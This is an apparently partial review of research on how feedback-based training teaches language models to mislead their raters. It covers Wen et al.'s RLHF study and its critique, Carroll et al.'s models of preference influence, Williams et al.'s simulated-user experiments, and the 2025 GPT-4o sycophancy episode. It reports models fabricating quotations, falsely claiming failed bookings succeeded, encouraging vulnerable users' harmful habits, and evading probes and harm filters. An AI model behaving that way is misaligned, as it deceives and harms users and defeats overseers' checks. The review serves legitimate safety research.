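These results come from proofs and very small simulations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people on the output of language models. Other researchers had prompted or trained models to deceive on purpose, but Wen and colleagues studied whether ordinary training would make a model more misleading when nobody intended it.

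The researchers used two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs, which the benchmark checks with an average of 34 tests each. They used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, each with 7 billion parameters, and compared each model before and after RLHF.

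For questions, they tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained to imitate people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment. A general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. This reward's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters.

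Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and correct judgments earned them more money.

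| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the model's work, but the work was hardly more correct. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. They also became more confident in their mistakes. They more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer to a question was right, and more often said they were 75% sure that a wrong program was right.

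Lack of effort does not explain the decline. The evaluators used the full three minutes per question before and after RLHF. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the model's work after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The decline was also widespread, with the error rate rising for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

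### How the models misled evaluators

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly afterwards. When asked about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its choice. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its reasoning errors were subtler.

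The programs became harder to check after RLHF. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on running tests than on reading the code, and their tests were often too easy. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

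Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. The original probe scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained with RLHF, even the improved probe did little better than chance. One possible explanation is that the sleeper agent's training gave it a distinct internal state for writing bad code, whereas an ordinary model can write a wrong program without representing it as wrong. If so, success at detecting deliberately trained deception is weak evidence that a probe can detect this kind of error.

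### What the reward models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) make the most detailed challenge to these findings, which they had hoped to build on. They examined the code and found that the reward models for question answering received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, the models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

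The model in training was also missing most of each passage, because the software cut passages to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened versions did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. When a model cannot find the right answer and its grader cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except persuasion.

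They then reran the training for the general reward model with several fixes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

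Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing text, but this last test does not fully support this explanation. With the text missing again, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the smaller repairs must also have had some effect. Their test for reward hacking is also stricter than the original paper's concern that approval would rise while accuracy stayed the same.

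The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The software shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that they had limited the information by design, because people who evaluate models in practice also have limited information. The first author pointed to an earlier experiment in which human judges had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text does not discuss this. Wen's reply is partly convincing for the reward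 model, since nobody can read nearly 4,000 words in three minutes. It is less convincing for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to withhold the text from the model answering the questions.

Given this critique, the experiment is still evidence that a model can learn to fool people by training against a grader that lacks the relevant facts, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, or of how large such an effect would be. The human evaluators did have the passage, and they still accepted far more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem rather than the training software, but the control cannot distinguish the effect of ordinary human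 weakness from that of the missing passage.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they did not test whether people could spot the 28% of answers that were still wrong in their repaired version. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and think the risk is plausible for future models. Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best. A stronger model would probably get more of these questions right, but its remaining errors might be harder to see.

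### Length, confidence and agreement

People who can't fully check an answer tend to judge it by its manner. In 2023 experiments cited by Wen and colleagues, people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive (Hosking and colleagues), agreed with the user (Sharma and colleagues) or were long (Kabir and colleagues). The preference for agreement is the bias most closely tied to the sycophancy that appeared in ChatGPT in 2025.

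A reward model that learns from such ratings can pass the bias on to the language model trained against it. Singhal and colleagues, also in 2023, trained a language model against a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the language model produced longer answers of lower quality. The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for manner, so if raters tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, the fitted model rewards length.

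Raters can also prefer long outputs because they contain useful evidence. In the NumPy example, the suspicious rater dislikes the long log but still scores it higher because it proves that the installation worked. A developer who penalised every long output would remove some padding, but also some evidence that raters need.

The evaluators in the question experiment were probably less likely than typical raters to agree with the model. Wen and colleagues began with 45 people and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially those who went along with whatever the model argued. In the programming experiment, they kept 10 of 20 people after removing those who cheated or wrote careless tests. Ordinary users who rate a chatbot are not screened this way and may spend only a minute on each judgment.

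### What has helped raters

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they did not test the seemingly obvious remedy of giving raters more time. Panels of three to five people determined the correct answers to their questions by reading without a time limit, so careful readers can settle such questions. But this does not show how well the same readers would resist a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

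Later steps in training can also waste the time raters spend. The task-specific reward model learned from careful judgments by people who had no time limit, but it had no access to the passage, so it could not learn to check arguments against the text. Training against this model raised the evaluators' error rate more than training against the general reward model did.

Experienced evaluators also approved bad work. The ten programmers knew Python well, and some had taken part in programming competitions, but they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. Wen and colleagues did not compare them with stronger or weaker programmers, so the experiment does not show how much expertise helps. The programmers lacked good tests. Rewarding the model's programs for passing all of the benchmark's tests, rather than only the two easiest, made them more correct. This suggests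 that a developer would gain more from better tests than from asking people to check more carefully.

AI systems can also help the rater by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, or arguing against each other while a person judges. According to Wen and colleagues, most experiments had not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, except for work by Saunders and colleagues on model-written critiques. Help that catches ordinary slips may not catch errors that have survived training against a rater, because that training removes the easily visible ones first.

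There is better evidence for letting the grader see more. In the rerun of the question experiment, accuracy rose once both the policy and the reward model had the passage. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports less deception in small language-model agents when an AI monitor reads the full record of their actions and a second AI system checks the monitor's accusations. Both results concern automatic graders, which can easily read a long record. For human raters, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgments based on the full record with many cheap ones based on a partial view. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did. This only works if the answers are truthful, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

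*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes raters who cannot see what happened from users who mispredict what will follow, such as someone who is pleased with a recommendation but regrets acting on it a week later. A fuller log would help the rater in the installation example but not this user, because the information she needs does not exist yet when she gives her rating.

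## Systems that influence the people who rate them

A system that deals with a user every day can change what she wants, and her later ratings will then partly reflect its influence. This differs from regret over a recommendation, where she has learned how it turned out but may still want the same things as before. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how this influence affects training. Its first example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would then be content with habits she had asked for help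 to avoid.

### Rewards that change with the person

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and a single reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP):

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the sets of possible states and actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change both the world and the person's judgment of it.

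In their main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy material, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state he scores the material at −100. As a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. Suppose training adds up the scores that Bob gives at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

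$$U_{RT}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Bob is still a sceptic when the system first shows him the material, so the first step scores −100. By the second step he is a believer and gives +100, which brings the total to zero. The third step takes it to +100. After $n$ steps of unbroken influence, the total is

$$-100+100(n-1)=100(n-2)$$

which is 800 after ten steps. With any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward influences Bob every time, although he would have refused at the start. Nobody has to design the system to change his mind. His mind is part of the environment, and changing it is one way to raise the total. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

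A single reward function could take Bob's cognitive state as an input, just as it could take the position of a robot's arm, but somebody would still have to decide which version of Bob judges each step. If it is Bob as he is at that step, the result is real-time reward again. One could accept that result and argue that Bob really is better off as a happy believer. That argument assumes that the sceptic's and the believer's scores are on the same scale and that their sum over time measures how well Bob's life goes. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

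One cannot tell from the numbers alone that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give another version of the example, with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired user into a more energetic state of mind. Many people would welcome that influence. A rule that gives the right answer for Bob may therefore give the wrong one for the trainer's user.

### Locking in the first answer

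One apparent solution is to learn Bob's preferences at the start and have the system follow them from then on. Every step then uses the reward function of his initial cognitive state, $\theta_0$:

$$U_{IR}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The best policy leaves Bob alone if he is a sceptic when the developer asks him, but keeps him a believer if he is already one. If he later returned to his natural state and no longer wanted conspiracy theories, the policy would influence him to become a believer again, because only his first answer counts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because a believer will probably say he wants to remain one.

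Lock-in can also happen without a dramatic change in the user's views. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers then train it on long simulated conversations scored by those preferences, it will probably encourage the same patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about personalised assistants that serve a user's current preferences without allowing for later changes in the user or in society.

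A system that follows a person's initial preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. A system that follows this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates the life, and his new self scores each step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his new self's scores do not count. With other numbers, the later unhappiness could be arbitrarily large.

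### Looking further ahead, or less far

Since influencing Bob increases total reward only from the third step, a developer might train the system to look just one or two steps ahead. This prevents some kinds of influence, because a system cannot learn to persuade someone over ten steps if its training covers only two. It also removes the incentive for influence that lowers reward now and raises it later. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about long horizons for a person with two possible cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the long-run average reward after influence is higher than the best available without it, influence is the best policy once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss of reward happens once and the gain continues.

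A short horizon can also encourage influence if the harm comes later. Clickbait, for example, increases a reader's engagement at first but later makes her distrust the recommendations. With a horizon of one step, the best policy serves clickbait to anyone who still trusts the recommendations, whereas a longer horizon takes the later loss into account. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

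### Eight objectives and their trade-offs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count. The table shows the policies that these objectives select for Bob, who starts as a sceptic, and for Derek, who starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Policy for Bob | Policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence him | Leave him alone |
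| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | Influence him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the system | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system does not alter his natural development | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
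| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the developer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state he could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward because raters judge replies after reading them. This gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. If Bob gives his rating only after becoming a believer, influencing him once earns +100, so the best policy influences him even with a horizon of one step. Flattery and hidden errors can also raise ratings by affecting the rater before she compares the replies.

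ParetoUD, one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, takes the most cautious approach. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that no cognitive state the person could reach would rate it below doing nothing. If $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect when cognitive state $\theta$ scores every step, the condition is

$$J_\theta(\pi)\ge J_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

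where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that nobody could improve for one cognitive state without making it worse for another. It permits influence that all the person's possible selves would accept. But for both Bob and the user of the personal trainer, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, so the rule blocks welcome influence along with the unwelcome kind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that caution alone makes alignment trivial in this way unless developers also have some standard for judging changes in preferences. Its own position is that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

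Doing nothing is also hard to define for some products. A news feed has to show something, and any selection of stories affects the reader. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the neutral choice in their clickbait example and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

The examples are tiny and use hand-picked numbers, so they cannot show how often real systems have an incentive to influence people, but they do show that each objective can fail. The analysis also assumes that the developer already knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. If choosing an objective is hard even with that knowledge, better data will not settle the choice. A real developer would also have to learn the reward functions from ratings that mix lasting preferences with moods and mistaken beliefs.

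### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

An incentive matters only if training produces a system that exploits it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens with language models that talked to simulated users. They studied feedback gaming, a kind of reward hacking in which a system gets good ratings by misleading or influencing its raters.

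Their training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Ordinary RLHF requires comparisons between replies to the same prompt, but chatbot users mostly leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. KTO can train a model on these separate labels. It makes positively labeled replies more likely and negatively labeled ones less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model.

Williams and colleagues repeated the process over many rounds. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, ignored the rest, and trained the model on these examples before the next round. In most runs they sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round, which would give ten examples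 of each kind. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained only on the best conversations, produced similar results more slowly and less reliably.

The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already received safety training. The same model simulated the users in most settings, and GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the advice setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 128,000 different opening situations in 28 sub-environments, such as gambling, smoking and hotel reservations. Conversations had one or two turns.

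| Setting | Opening situations | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | Wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 12,800 | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
| Advice | 25,600 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | Reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

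Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, apart from some cases in the advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid notice.

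In the booking setting, users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to talk the user out of booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. This is another case of partial observability, since users cannot see the failed call to the booking tool.

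The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the model's reply affected what the user did and therefore how the user rated the rest of the conversation. A program estimated the probability that the user would take the harmful action, then drew the outcome at random using that probability. Users who took the action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Training greatly increased the share of users who took it. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversation had only one turn, so the model learned to exploit attitudes users already had. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can exploit weaknesses in people's judgment than that it can change their preferences over time.

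### Singling out the vulnerable

Most people who ask a therapist about an addiction would probably rate honest advice well. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated the model highly for approving of their habits, and others, who did not. They gave the model notes about each user, which for gameable users described traits such as dependence on the chatbot or readiness to follow its suggestions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

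A simple calculation shows why a large majority of sensible users does not prevent this. Suppose harmful encouragement gains $g$ points with a gameable user and loses $\ell$ points with anyone else, and let $p$ be the share of gameable users. If the model has to treat everyone alike, encouragement raises the average rating only when

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,\ell$$

With $p=0.02$, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If the model can tell the two groups apart, encouraging only the gameable users raises the average whenever $g$ is positive, however small $p$ is. More varied raters can collectively vote against a bad habit that affects everybody, but they give little protection against behaviour they never see.

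The selection rule may also have helped. The program kept only the best-rated 6.25% of conversations as positive examples, so if it ranked all users together, an enthusiastic 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of those examples. Real thumbs-up data could have a similar bias if people who feel strongly are more likely to click.

The word "gullible" in a user's notes is an obvious clue, so Williams and colleagues tried others, using an even mix of gameable and other users:

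- When they removed the notes but left fairly clear hints in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. They suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- When the hints were hard to recognise, the model struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns.
- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
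- When the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, the model learned that users who liked red were gameable and those who liked blue were not.

The colour experiment shows that the model could learn when to give bad advice from any detail that predicted a good rating for it, without needing to understand vulnerability. Paid raters are less exposed to this because a model usually has no information about the person rating its reply, so it can only learn what works on average.

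Williams and colleagues also examined the model's stated reasons by taking a model from a run with 10% gameable users and telling it to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. This reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful behaviour, which it usually justified as good for the user. In the case of a restaurant owner who had quit methamphetamine three days earlier, the model wrote in its scratchpad that a small dose would help him keep his job. The prompt pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Still, anyone using the scratchpad to check this model would often have found apparent concern for the user's welfare.

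### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add examples from two public collections of safety data, HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF, to the training data in every round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. A likely reason is that ordinary safety examples do not mention the particular users and situations in which harm earned high ratings, so the model could fit both the safety data and the ratings.

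The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction to detect harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale, rejecting anything scored above 2. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline cases to produce harmful replies consistently. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to recognise subtle steering. With the filter in place, the booking model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from booking instead, even though the filter had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions described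 hiding errors from the user as deceptive. The filter had more information than the user, but it still had to judge whether a discouraging remark, such as one about the weather, was manipulative or innocent.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) and one of toxic language. Scores often hardly changed after training, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, they did not differ from the original model's. The sycophancy tests check things such as whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and do not include situations like a lonely gambler asking for permission. The model's behaviour carried over to other situations in the experiment, and a model from the advice setting consistently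 lied about bookings, so the low scores do not mean that it had merely memorised a few conversations.

Adding safety data to the training mix improved the test scores but did not remove the harm in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the remedy had worked. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of prompts used in training. In those replies, an AI judge could recognise the open encouragement but often missed the subtler steering. Only the developer can easily make this check, because outside evaluators would need access to the training prompts, which with real users would be private conversations.

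### How much the simulation matters

The main objection to the experiment is that no real person took part. The researchers decided how gameable users would react, and a language model followed their instructions. They acknowledge that it was unrealistic for the booking tool to always fail and for harmful choices to lead to good experiences. The simulated users also rated every reply, while most real users rate very few.

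Williams and colleagues reply that their result does not depend on how the typical user behaves. The 2% experiment suggests that if a small minority reward harmful replies, a model can learn to identify them. This is a good answer to the objection that most people would not behave like the simulated users. It does not show that a real minority would rate replies often and consistently enough for a model to learn this, or that real conversations would contain equally useful clues about who these users are. The experiments with harder clues partly address the second gap, but half the users in them were gameable.

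Williams and colleagues also argue that a test with real users would be expensive and, in settings such as addiction, possibly unethical. As evidence from people, they cite the study by Wen and colleagues, but that support is weaker now that the study's reward models are known never to have seen the passages. They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their account, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users and have weaker safeguards.

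Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training, so the result is not peculiar to one model. All of these models are small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. They could not confirm this for longer conversations, because training on up to ten steps was too unstable to produce clearly more harm than training on one or two.

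The simulation could overstate or understate how much manipulation real users would reward. They might notice manipulation that a small language model rewards, or they might reward kinds that the simulation doesn't include. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that studies may reach invalid conclusions when simulated users fail to reproduce human behaviour.

### Evidence from real conversations

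Later research with real people has tested parts of the argument. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, using an automated method that kept them private. They looked for exchanges that could give people false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe risk was most common for false beliefs, where it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That is well below 2%, but it is a share of conversations, not people, and vulnerable users don't necessarily reward bad advice.

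Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave the potentially more harmful reply a higher score. These results support a central assumption of the simulation, that some real users reward replies that may be bad for them. They do not show that training on the ratings caused the replies, since people who want approval may both ask for it and reward it, and some may want to leave decisions to someone else.

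In most conversations where the risk was false belief, that risk also grew over many turns. The assistant typically confirmed what the user already suspected, and the user then built on that and asked for more. The assistant rarely invented claims outright. When people asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages, the risk usually stayed about the same from turn to turn.

In a small number of cases, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on what the assistant told them. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many quickly regretted it. In about 50 others, people adopted false beliefs, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users went on believing, though some may have changed their minds later, since the method could detect regret only if the user mentioned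 it in the same conversation. If a developer asked for ratings a week later, users in the first group might correct their thumbs-up, but those in the second would probably repeat it, just as Bob would approve of the system that had converted him.

Users can also be satisfied with chatbots that researchers have designed to manipulate them. *Power of Words* (2025) tested chatbots that used persuasive strategies to get people to reveal private information. Users rated some of these chatbots about as highly for trust and satisfaction as an ordinary one. They gave even higher ratings to a chatbot that adapted its strategy, and found its manner polite and warm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites another experiment, in which chatbots given hidden objectives but no instructions about tactics steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. These studies show that prompted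 models can manipulate people and that satisfaction ratings may not reveal it, but they do not show that training on ratings would produce the same tactics.

Unlike the standard tests that Williams and colleagues used, the experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far participants' beliefs and behaviour change. The experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and some decisions have real stakes. Such experiments could detect influence that a sycophancy quiz would miss, but a model that manipulates only a few recognisable users could still pass if none of those users took part.

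### Training on real people's ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of training. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ratings that people around the world had given to chatbots two years earlier. One fine-tuned model learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a separate numerical profile for each person. The researchers then invited 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, to talk to these two models, as well as the original model and a version that received information about the participant in its prompt. Participants talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, without knowing which was which, about topics such as their values, a controversial issue or their emotional wellbeing.

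Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two. The fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, wrote longer replies and did more to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues worry that people reward these traits in a short test even though the traits may be harmful in the long term. The change was far milder than encouraging theft or drug use, but the ratings came from real people who had not been selected for being gullible.

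The personalised version did only slightly better than the version trained on everyone's ratings, which suggests that a modest number of ratings per person gives a model little to exploit about each individual. This is only partly reassuring, because the models in the simulated therapy setting didn't need separate profiles either. They learned from pooled ratings and used clues in the conversation. Kirk and colleagues note that their own pooled model may similarly adapt to people through the kinds of prompts they write. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but accepts that detailed knowledge of a user's values and weaknesses could help a system manipulate that user. It also warns that a system might gradually shift a user's preferences to suit the system's owner.

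Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in much the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individual judgments poorly. They chose different topics, varied less from one another and were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen. Their conversations also developed differently in response to feedback. For the debate about Williams and colleagues, this suggests that simulated users may be adequate for showing which model people prefer on average, but are poor at predicting how a particular minority would respond over repeated rounds of training.

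The real participants rated the fine-tuned models after training had ended, so their reactions did not shape another version. A company that trains a chatbot on its own users' ratings does use their reactions to shape the next version, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

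## The ChatGPT update trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. An update that month made the model flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation a few days later, and on 2 May OpenAI followed it with a detailed account. Together they give this sequence of events:

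| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored usage and feedback, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A company can edit it in minutes, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that such edits affect a model's output less than further training does.

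The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was also sycophantic, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering.

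### How a new signal can weaken an old one

In OpenAI's account, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and the other changes in the update weakened the influence of a "primary reward signal" that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI has not explained what the primary signal measures or how it combines its various signals. A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine them:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

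Here $r_k$ is the score that signal $k$ gives to reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that signal.

The following example is invented. A user plans to spend his savings on a café and asks for an opinion. A candid reply points out that the rent is too high, and a flattering reply calls the plan brilliant. The primary signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 5. The user-rating signal gives them 4 and 9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the candid reply leads by

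$$3(1-w)-5w=3-8w$$

The last column of the table uses the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, with $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives each reply half the time.

| Weight of user ratings | Score of candid reply | Score of flattering reply | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 73% |

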